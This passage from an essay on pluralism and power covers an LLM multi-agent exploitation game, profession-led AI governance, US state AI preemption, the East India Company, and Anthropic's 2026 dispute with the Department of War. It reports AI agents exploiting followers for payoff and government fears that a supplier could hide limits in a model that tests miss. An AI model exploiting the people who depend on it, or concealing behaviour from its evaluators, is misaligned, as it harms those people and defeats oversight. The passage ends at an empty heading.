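Here *d* is the amount the centre takes per round, *L* is the number of rounds in a term, *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, and *α* is the chance that an exploited follower notices and leaves. The left side is the future loss if the follower leaves, and the right side is the gain from exploitation.

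The experiment set the fee at 1, the loss from giving up control at 0.6 and the exploitation payment at 0.4. A term lasted five rounds, the game had a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and exploited followers always left. With these numbers, an agent gains from joining a group only if the group has at least three members. A centre that exploits one follower for a full term gains about 1.96 on average. Losing that follower for good outweighs this gain in a group of seven, where the loss is about 2.26, but not in a group of eight, where it is about 1.70. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five groups, so that none has more than seven members, for the threat of leaving to deter every centre from exploitation.

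The researchers then had 30 copies of a language model, GPT-6 Luna, play the game in ten runs of 20 terms each. Half the runs began with one randomly chosen agent in charge of all the others, and half began with every agent on its own. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff.

Rival centres appeared in every run. Exploited followers had to leave their group and could then join another or offer to lead a new one. Agents almost always volunteered to lead when they could. In 117 of the 200 terms, at least two groups of three to seven members existed at once. This didn't last, because agents looking for lower fees joined the bigger groups, some of which reached 14 members before exploitation drove members out and the cycle began again.

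Luna centres started exploiting someone new in 20.8 per cent of their decisions in groups of three to seven, and in 28.0 per cent in larger groups. GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model tested on the same decisions, did so in 31.5 and 44.0 per cent. For Luna, the danger to any one follower rose somewhat less than these figures suggest, because it picked out a smaller share of followers in large groups.

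According to the formula, the smaller groups should have had no exploitation. But the formula assumes that nobody replaces a follower who leaves, and in the experiment new members often arrived and old ones came back. Sol's written explanations relied heavily on this possibility. Centres ended up with nearly all the savings from sharing the fee. In the runs that began with a single ruler, they took more than the total savings, so their followers would have been better off alone.

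A simulation like this can't show how often real leaders, or AI agents with other instructions, would exploit people, because its 30 agents were all copies of one model and were told to be selfish. They had no elections or courts, and they couldn't warn one another about a bad centre or leave together. The model may also have been repeating what people have written about similar games. The arithmetic of leaving is more useful than the agents' behaviour. One customer who leaves a company with a billion users costs it almost nothing, especially if another signs up the same day. To put pressure on a very large organisation, people usually have to leave in large numbers or have some way to resist it without leaving.

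### Letting professions govern AI in their own fields

The Cosmos Institute wants to apply Ostrom's ideas to the use of AI. Oncologists learn where a diagnostic tool fails by using it on patients, much as irrigators learn where a canal leaks by farming beside it. A central regulator cannot have this knowledge in advance, so the institute would leave many decisions to bodies within each field:

- A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe.
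- A malpractice insurer could set its prices according to whether doctors follow professional norms.
- A purchasing officer could refuse to buy systems that fall short of a professional body's standards.
- Universities and open-source communities could develop norms of their own.

None of this requires a new law. AI companies would have to satisfy many bodies at once, which is harder than capturing one regulator. The institute would leave a few larger problems, such as the theft of advanced models and limits on dangerous capabilities, to national governments or agreements between them.

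The institute concedes that the same few companies would still control the most powerful models, and that "no amount of deployment-side checks and balances can change that". This is a serious limitation. A hospital can turn down one company's product, but if three companies make all the good ones and these share a fault, the hospital must either accept the fault or do without. It will give up more by doing without as the products improve.

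Another objection, from a reader's comment on the institute's essay, is that Ostrom's irrigators wanted both to use the water and to make the canals last, whereas taxi drivers who declare self-driving cars unsafe may simply be protecting their jobs. A syndic who closes a canal for no good reason loses his own crop, but doctors who ban a good diagnostic tool might protect their incomes while harming their patients.

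Insurers and hospital purchasers would help here, because many of them would like a cheaper tool that works, but they can't overrule a licensing board. Ostrom's third principle suggests giving patients a say in making the rules, since they are among the people most affected. Some court or legislature should also be able to hear an appeal, because otherwise the profession would be judging a dispute in which it is a party.

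### The fight over state AI laws

The United States already has two levels of government that could regulate AI. States can pass their own laws, but Congress can override, or preempt, them on many subjects. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Republicans and Democrats have both supported such laws. Texas requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

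Opponents of these laws have tried to stop them through Congress and by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force was in place by January, but in May the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous had stalled.

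In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI or punishing developers for what other people do with their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the plan, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide how their own agencies use AI. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that state AI laws are already invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has opposed each step on the ground that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

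A state can keep its legal powers and still back down. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, so a large company sided with the federal government instead of checking it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mostly on notices. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to weaken the original act.

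The case for a single national rule is better than the lobbying might suggest. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covers a debate held on 1 December. The trade group's president, Matt Schruers, pointed out there that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information they need to do it. Such conflicts are especially expensive for small companies. A state that regulates how developers train a model also affects people elsewhere, since no company wants to train a separate version for each state.

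Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, suggested at the same debate that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. This is close to Ostrom's view that Canadian fisheries needed national rules for the open sea but not for the inshore villages. This division works only if the national rules exist. MacCleery complains that the White House plan would remove state protections and put very little in their place.

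Congress has been moving towards a compromise. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years but let them regulate its use. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

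In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This "floor" would set a national minimum and let states add to it, much as nested institutions do. Companies would still face some of the variety in state laws that Schruers objects to, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as stronger.

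At the start of December 2026 there was still no federal statute overriding state AI laws in general. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Even if the new Congress passes the bill, Trump can veto it, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto on their own.

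## The East India Company: a corporation that became a government

Valencia's water court has authority only over water, but the English East India Company gained powers beyond its original right to trade. By 1765 it had its own army and the right to tax Bengal. It belonged to private shareholders, and its directors met in London. Parliament first put serious limits on it in 1773 but didn't take over the government of India until 1858.

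### A monopoly and a ten-month delay

The Crown's charter of 1600 gave the Company a monopoly of English trade with the East Indies and let it make laws and punish offenders, provided the laws didn't conflict with England's. From 1661 the Company could raise its own troops and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. It gained control of Bombay in 1669 and could mint coins from 1677. The political scientist Swati Srivastava explains in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) that such grants were common at the time. European rulers shared out powers of government among ship captains, towns and trading companies, often without settling who had the final say. Her study draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders.

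The Company defended its monopoly by pointing to the forts that the monopoly had helped it build. In the early 1680s it had the Admiralty stop a ship on the Thames because the owner, Thomas Sandys, planned to trade in the East without a licence. The Company argued in court that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, troops and diplomacy that made the trade possible. Sandys's side replied that this made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court ruled for the Company, but on the ground that the King had the right to control the trade. It added that nearly a hundred years of possession "will in time give a right".

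Distance made supervision very difficult. A letter from Calcutta and its reply took about ten months, so officials could start a war and agree terms before London could respond. The directors also used distance to keep the English government out. They insisted that their agents obtain grants from the Mughal emperors, who ruled much of India, in the Company's name rather than the English nation's. In 1689, when the Company still needed Mughal permission to operate, the directors told their council in Bombay that raising revenue mattered as much as trade, because revenue would "make us a nation in India".

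### Plassey and the taxes of Bengal

The Company already had a private army when the Mughal empire weakened. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, attacked its fort at Calcutta. Company forces under Robert Clive retook the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. Srivastava puts the gains from the victory at £232 million in today's money. At first the Company kept another nawab, Mir Jafar, on the throne while it held the revenue and the real control. Clive explained that other Europeans might refuse to recognise the Company as Bengal's ruler, which would cost it money.

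In 1765 the Company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal emperor. It could now use taxes to pay soldiers, who could help it secure more taxes. Clive wanted three European regiments of a thousand men each immediately, and called this the only way to get "Riches and Stability". In 1769 he told Parliament that the Company was sovereign over 20 million people, with an annual income of £5 million to £6 million and an army of 50,000.

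The MP Edmund Burke gave higher figures in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*: 30 million people, £7 million in annual revenue and 60,000 soldiers. Both men were trying to impress an audience, and Burke admitted that the population was hard to calculate. But the revenue figures are plausible, since Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for more than a decade, put the revenue of Bengal alone at £5.5 million, according to *The Impeachment and Trial*. By 1800 the Company had a larger military force than England.

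### How Parliament came to depend on the Company

In 1767 the Company's directors announced that the British public had no claim on Bengal's taxes. Some politicians thought the territory belonged to the Crown, and Parliament held an inquiry. The Company ended the dispute by agreeing to pay the government £400,000 a year, without settling who owned Bengal. This gave the government a stake in the revenue whose collection it was supposed to supervise.

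The payments soon stopped. Corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers left the Company short of money, and by 1772 it needed a £1.5 million bailout. This gave ministers some power over it, but they had a lot to lose if it collapsed.

Many powerful families had a personal interest in the Company through their sons. Hastings said he had 250 young gentlemen under him, some from the best families in England, all hoping to go home rich. Burke told MPs that Hastings therefore held "two hundred and fifty of your children as his hostages". An MP whose son was waiting for a profitable post in Calcutta had a reason not to act against Hastings.

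### Smith and Burke on merchants as rulers

In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the Company's interests as a ruler conflicted with its interests as a merchant. A ruler who lives on land taxes does better when people produce more and sell it at good prices. A merchant with a monopoly keeps rival buyers out so that he can buy cheaply, and production shrinks to what he can sell at a high profit. Smith thought the Company's directors would nearly always choose the merchant's quick profit, even though a ruler's steady revenue was worth more.

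Adam Smith had heard that local chiefs of the Company sometimes ordered peasants to plough up a field of poppies and plant rice. The chiefs claimed to be preventing a food shortage, but really wanted a better price for opium they already held. When they expected opium to be unusually profitable, they had grain ploughed up to make room for poppies. Smith's account is second-hand, but it shows the conflict between the Company's roles as trader and ruler, since an ordinary opium dealer has no power to order a competitor's crop destroyed.

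The officials in India had even less reason to govern well than the directors. They traded on their own account, in a wider range of goods than the Company did, and Smith thought it foolish to expect clerks ten thousand miles away to stop on their employers' orders. A council of merchants also had no customary authority over the population, so it could rule only by force, which made its government "military and despotical". Smith blamed the situation rather than the men, and thought their loudest critics would probably have behaved no better. According to *Adam Smith on the Wretched Spirit of Monopoly in the East Indies*, he objected to the same body holding both economic and political power, and wanted Parliament to abolish the monopoly and supervise the Company more closely.

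Smith assumed the Company's owners would have some regard for a country that belonged to them. Burke thought even this weak restraint had gone by 1783. The shares that qualified a man to be a director paid about £160 a year, while a director's son newly arrived in Bengal might sell a single contract for £40,000. People therefore bought shares for the votes, and used the votes to protect whoever handed out the contracts. Officials who had made fortunes in India were in effect choosing the directors who were supposed to control them.

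Burke was arguing for a bill to take the government of India away from the Company, and he had defended its charter in the 1760s, so he may have exaggerated somewhat. The minutes that Srivastava studied suggest that the directors did not simply follow others, and that some of the trouble started with them in London. From the 1760s they increasingly described their power as their own right, not something lent to them by the Crown or Parliament.

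### Eighty-five years of reform

In 1773 Parliament resolved that the Company's territory and its civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". The directors replied that they would rather go without the bailout than accept the terms. Lord North, the prime minister, gave up the argument over who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's monopoly in place because it was the main way Indian wealth reached Britain. The Regulating Act that followed put Bengal under a governor-general, and Parliament gave the post to Hastings, already the senior official there. Parliament had established that it could intervene, but the Company still appointed most of the people who governed.

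This arrangement failed its first serious test. In 1782 the House of Commons called on the directors to remove Hastings. They agreed, then changed their minds, citing his success in a war against the Marathas, a rival Indian power. Burke added that the shareholders had ordered the reversal without looking at any documents.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further. It appointed six government commissioners to oversee India alongside the Company, gave the government final authority, and barred the Company from pursuing "schemes of conquest". The Company nevertheless fought two more wars against Mysore, in southern India, before 1800. The commissioners depended on the directors for information, and the directors often didn't know what was happening. When the directors had to decide which posts in India to abolish, they told Hastings that they couldn't find out what many were worth, and left the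 first decision to him.

Local knowledge that outsiders lacked was part of why Valencia's farmers kept control of their canals, but in Bengal it protected Company officials from the people meant to supervise them. Provincial councils there had to record their reasons and disagreements, so a careful reader in London could get some idea of what was happening. In 1781, Hastings replaced the councils with a committee in Calcutta and, according to Burke, told it that it need not record dissent.

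The Commons voted to impeach Hastings in 1786, and his trial before the House of Lords ran from 1788 to 1795. Hastings had claimed that his authority over Benares, which the Company had acquired from a neighbouring ruler, came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British statute. Burke, leading the prosecution, answered that no country had ever meant to give anyone absolute power. The Lords acquitted Hastings, as Burke had expected. But tickets to the trial had sold for as much as £50, and seven years of hearings had publicised the Company's violence and corruption and made it easier for Parliament to impose further controls.

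Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining monopoly, which covered tea and trade with China, in 1833. The Company then stopped trading. This removed the conflict of interest that Smith had described, but the Company went on governing India until 1858, when the British government began ruling directly after a major rebellion.

None of these reforms gave power to Indians, who had no vote for the Parliament that was taking charge of them. Complaining could also be dangerous. Nandakumar, a prominent Bengali official, was giving evidence against Hastings when British judges had him hanged for an unrelated crime. Burke called the hanging murder and remarked that no complaints from Indians had reached London since. British rule continued until 1947, almost ninety years after the Company's rule ended.

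### A company-state with a government franchise

Thomas Macaulay, a politician who also worked for the Company, thought it "very strange" in 1833 that a society of traders should rule an empire. In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern quotes the remark but rejects the idea that the merchants became rulers by accident. He argues that the Company was a political body long before Plassey, with taxes, wars, colonies and its own ideas about sovereignty. The early charters and the directors' letters support his account of what the Company wanted. But the Company was still far from being the "nation in India" it wanted to be, and until it had Bengal's revenue it could do little against a strong Mughal emperor. Anyone watching for a corporation that might become a government should therefore examine its legal powers early, before it has the means to use them fully.

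The political theorist David Ciepley, in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), argues that all corporations are somewhat like governments. In his account, the state grants a corporation its legal personality and its authority over the people inside it, while private investors supply the money and run the business. He rejects the common liberal view of a corporation as a contract among private owners, because no private contract creates that personality or authority. Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments", neither simply public nor simply private. He argues that they need their own rules, and that treating them as private associations gives them rights they shouldn't have.

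On this view, a pluralist can defend a church's independence, perhaps because its group personality doesn't come from the state, without having to defend a trading company's in the same way. But the state can control a franchise only if it can withdraw it. The East India Company held grants from the Crown, Parliament and the Mughal emperor, and could use one grant against another, as Hastings did over Benares.

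Burke accepted that the Company had paid for its charter several times over and that its legal rights were beyond dispute. But he argued that all political power over other people is a trust for their benefit, and that whoever holds it must answer for how they use it. Parliament had sold the Company "our authority, not our control". He thought Parliament could take over a corporation only if the interests at stake were important and the abuse was serious, habitual and impossible to cure while the body kept its existing form. These conditions would protect most associations, but Parliament would decide whether they had been met, and it had shared in the Company's profits.

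### Resisting a ruler and becoming one

In 1773 the directors said they were defending their "essential rights" against abuse of the "powers of the State". A church or a union might say the same, and the directors had some of the strengths that pluralists want associations to have: their own income, friends in Parliament and a long-established legal position. These strengths helped them both to hold off Lord North and to keep ruling Bengal, an extreme example of the dual role of large organisations.

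Burke offered a way to distinguish the two uses of independence. He said Magna Carta was a charter "to restrain power, and to destroy monopoly", whereas the Company's charter created power and monopoly. We can ask whether any body's independence mainly protects its members or gives it power over other people. The answer will often be a matter of degree, because many bodies do both. A professional society, for example, can protect its members' judgement and also keep competitors out.

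The Company had much of what a ruler needs, including money, troops and well-paid jobs for the sons of MPs. Parliament could overrule it from the start, but for decades lacked the information and had little incentive to do so. Shareholders could sell their shares, and officials usually planned to go home with a fortune, after which, as Smith put it, they wouldn't care if the whole country "was swallowed up by an earthquake". Bengali farmers had more need to get away from the Company, but they had no such choice.

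The Company became a ruler, though only abroad. In the early 1800s Parliament complained that the Company's wealth would have endangered the stability of the British state if it had been closer to home. By then politicians had begun to lose patience with shared sovereignty. Srivastava argues that the Company's claim to rule in its own right pushed them towards the doctrine, held by Hobbes and others, that sovereignty cannot be divided. She considers this as important a cause of the change as the loss of the American colonies. If she is right, the Company took so much power that it did lasting damage to the case for letting private bodies hold power.

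## Anthropic against the Department of War: a company refuses the state

A dispute in 2026 tested the case for letting private bodies hold power. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for two purposes. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, declared the company a risk to national security. One court found that declaration unlawful, but another upheld a parallel declaration under a different law.

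### From contract to ultimatum

Both sides accepted most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, letting AI systems kill people without a human making the decision).

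In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

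Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had plenty of other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and the second that it is too important to lose.

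Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received them, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

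### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, which differ in a few important words:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lawfare, a legal publication, traces it to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks with malware on a USB drive.
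- Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it.

Anthropic challenged the first designation, along with the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, in a federal trial court in California. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, challenges under the second law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

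The courts' first rulings differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

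The government's reasons changed during the litigation. Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government argued instead that the company might secretly build limits into a future version and that the department's tests might miss them.

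### Lin: punishment for speaking out

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which Congress wrote with hostile foreign powers in mind. The department also admitted to procedural errors. The law required it to find that no less drastic measure was reasonably available, but its records didn't show which ones it had considered.

Her more far-reaching finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing regardless of the speech.

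There was plenty of evidence about motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for years without anyone calling them a security risk. She also noted that, on the government's own later theory, accepting every term would not have spared Anthropic the designation, because it could still have secretly altered the model.

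She said the department was free to choose its suppliers, and did not order it to buy Claude. She objected to the additional penalties, especially the attempt to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

### Katsas: no bad motive needed

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Neomi Rao joined, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

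Katsas held that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and in his view this counts as "manipulating" the product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company's intentions might be "noble" but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also mattered little that Anthropic couldn't reach models already in use, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

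Henderson thought "otherwise manipulate" should mean something hostile, because other verbs in the law, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", describe hostile acts. The majority has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". But its reading is broad. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that an online software provider could now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

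The difference in wording explains how the courts could disagree about supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, because both designations relied heavily on Michael's memorandum. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic.

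The sequence of events gives some support to both Katsas and Lin. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, unless Anthropic accepted the term, which fits Katsas's account. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and the contract alone doesn't easily explain the memorandum's complaints about the press. The refusal and the criticism probably both contributed. If so, the important question is whether the government would have gone as far against a company that refused quietly, and Lin had the better evidence on that.

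On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of 20 November, the court had not said whether it would take the case. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

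### Who came to Anthropic's defence

A large and odd mix of people and groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They included Catholic moral theologians, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, former national security officials, civil liberties groups and former Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, also joined a brief. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* notes that the institute filed the only brief supporting the government.

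This is roughly what Tocqueville hoped associations would do. Many of these groups disagree about almost everything else, and some had no financial stake in the outcome. Briefs from trade associations and AI workers also helped Anthropic in California, where Lin cited them as evidence that the government's actions were frightening other people into silence. In Washington, a longer list of supporters failed to persuade two of the three judges. None of these groups could withhold anything the department needed, so their influence depended on how receptive the judges were.

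Press reports made the dispute public, which made it harder for either side to settle it quietly. They also preserved Hegseth's remarks for the court record. The department held the publicity against Anthropic, and Michael's memorandum treated it as part of the risk. A company that expects this reaction may keep its objections private, and the public would then know less about what the military wants from AI.

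Customers were less supportive. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic warned that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But investors don't seem to have been put off, since the company's reported valuation had risen to over $900 billion by September. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

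### Other suppliers were ready

Anthropic lost most of its bargaining power over the military because the military could buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break on 27 February. Amodei told his employees in a memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they acted in a personal capacity, and OpenAI kept its agreement.

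By September the department's chief technology officer had said that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic was like Galbraith's single worker who refuses a low wage, because the department had to replace only one supplier.

The companies replacing Anthropic now have less room to refuse than it had. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. The Secretary may never need to designate a second company, because the others have seen what happened to Anthropic.

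If all the leading AI companies refused together, the department would have to take their conditions seriously. But this would again show the dual role of large organisations, because a few companies agreeing among themselves on what an elected government may do would itself be an alarming concentration of power. The government could reasonably try to break it up.

### The export-control order of June 2026

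The Pentagon dispute concerned what the government buys, but the Commerce Department went further and interfered with what Anthropic could offer to anyone. On 12 June it used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Constantin reports that Indian developers lost access overnight. The models became available again on 1 July.

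Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now in effect licenses AI models. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said it created no licensing requirement. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to get approval before a release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

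The government can answer that it has always controlled exports of dangerous technology, and that a 19-day suspension is much milder than a ban. A short delay may well be justified if officials find a serious problem. The secrecy is more concerning than the delay. A normal licensing law tells applicants what they must show and lets them appeal if they fail. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Without published standards, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker.

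The government's power to order a model withdrawn threatens a company's independence more than the loss of a military contract does. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because it had many others, but a withdrawal order stops it from selling that model to any of them.

### The case for the government

The government's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). If suppliers can rule out lawful uses they disapprove of, military policy will depend partly on the consciences of executives whom the public cannot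 remove.

This argument doesn't depend on the department wanting to do anything sinister. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account the disagreement was about who decides, and a government might defend its right to decide even if it never planned to use that right.

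MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also quotes Katsas's practical concern that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander could still reasonably wonder whether the company would object to a future one.

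AI companies also concentrate power. A single training decision at Anthropic affects every copy of the next version of Claude, in hospitals and banks as well as in the army. The East India Company used its wealth and legal rights to resist Parliament while it governed Bengal, so pluralists shouldn't assume that a company defying a government is on the side of liberty. This year's limits protect people from surveillance, but another company might refuse to let the government use its model to investigate tax evasion or to enforce competition law against the company.

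### Replies

Anthropic's supporters can accept nearly all of this and still object to the designation. A supplier who declines to sell something for a certain purpose hasn't taken command of anything. Lawfare argues that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The department could end the contract and buy elsewhere, as Amodei had offered to help it do, and it soon did.

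Katsas thought the designation was little worse than an ordinary termination, since the department would have expressed the same security concerns in either case. This underestimates the effect on other companies. A contractor may go on using Claude elsewhere in its business after reading about a cancelled contract, but may remove it everywhere to be safe after hearing the words "national security risk".

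The appeal to democracy is also less decisive than it looks. Hegseth's department set the contract term without a vote in Congress. If Congress passed a law, after a public debate, on how the military may use AI for surveillance, a company that tried to obstruct it would have a much weaker case. "All lawful uses" lets the department make the initial decision about what is lawful, and in classified work outsiders may never find out what it decided. Private limits are a poor substitute for legislation, but they can be useful while no such law exists.

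Anthropic also claimed to know something about the product that the department didn't. A manufacturer that says a ladder won't hold two people isn't interfering with its customer's freedom. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance, where Amodei's objection was partly moral. It would also no longer apply once the models became reliable enough, so anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on principle will need a different argument.

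The worry about reliability is the hardest to answer, because soldiers need to know what their equipment will do. But the department could have addressed much of it with less drastic measures. It already tested each version of Claude before using it. According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June barred all suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if troops depend on it. Such a rule wouldn't catch a limit that a company hid in a new model before delivery, but excluding Anthropic wouldn't prevent another supplier from hiding one either. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

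Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate open limits from hidden ones. A military that has read a restriction in a contract can plan around it or choose another supplier. A company that hid controls in a weapons system would deserve to lose the business, because the military could not plan around them. Henderson made a similar distinction when she wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

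### How independent Anthropic is

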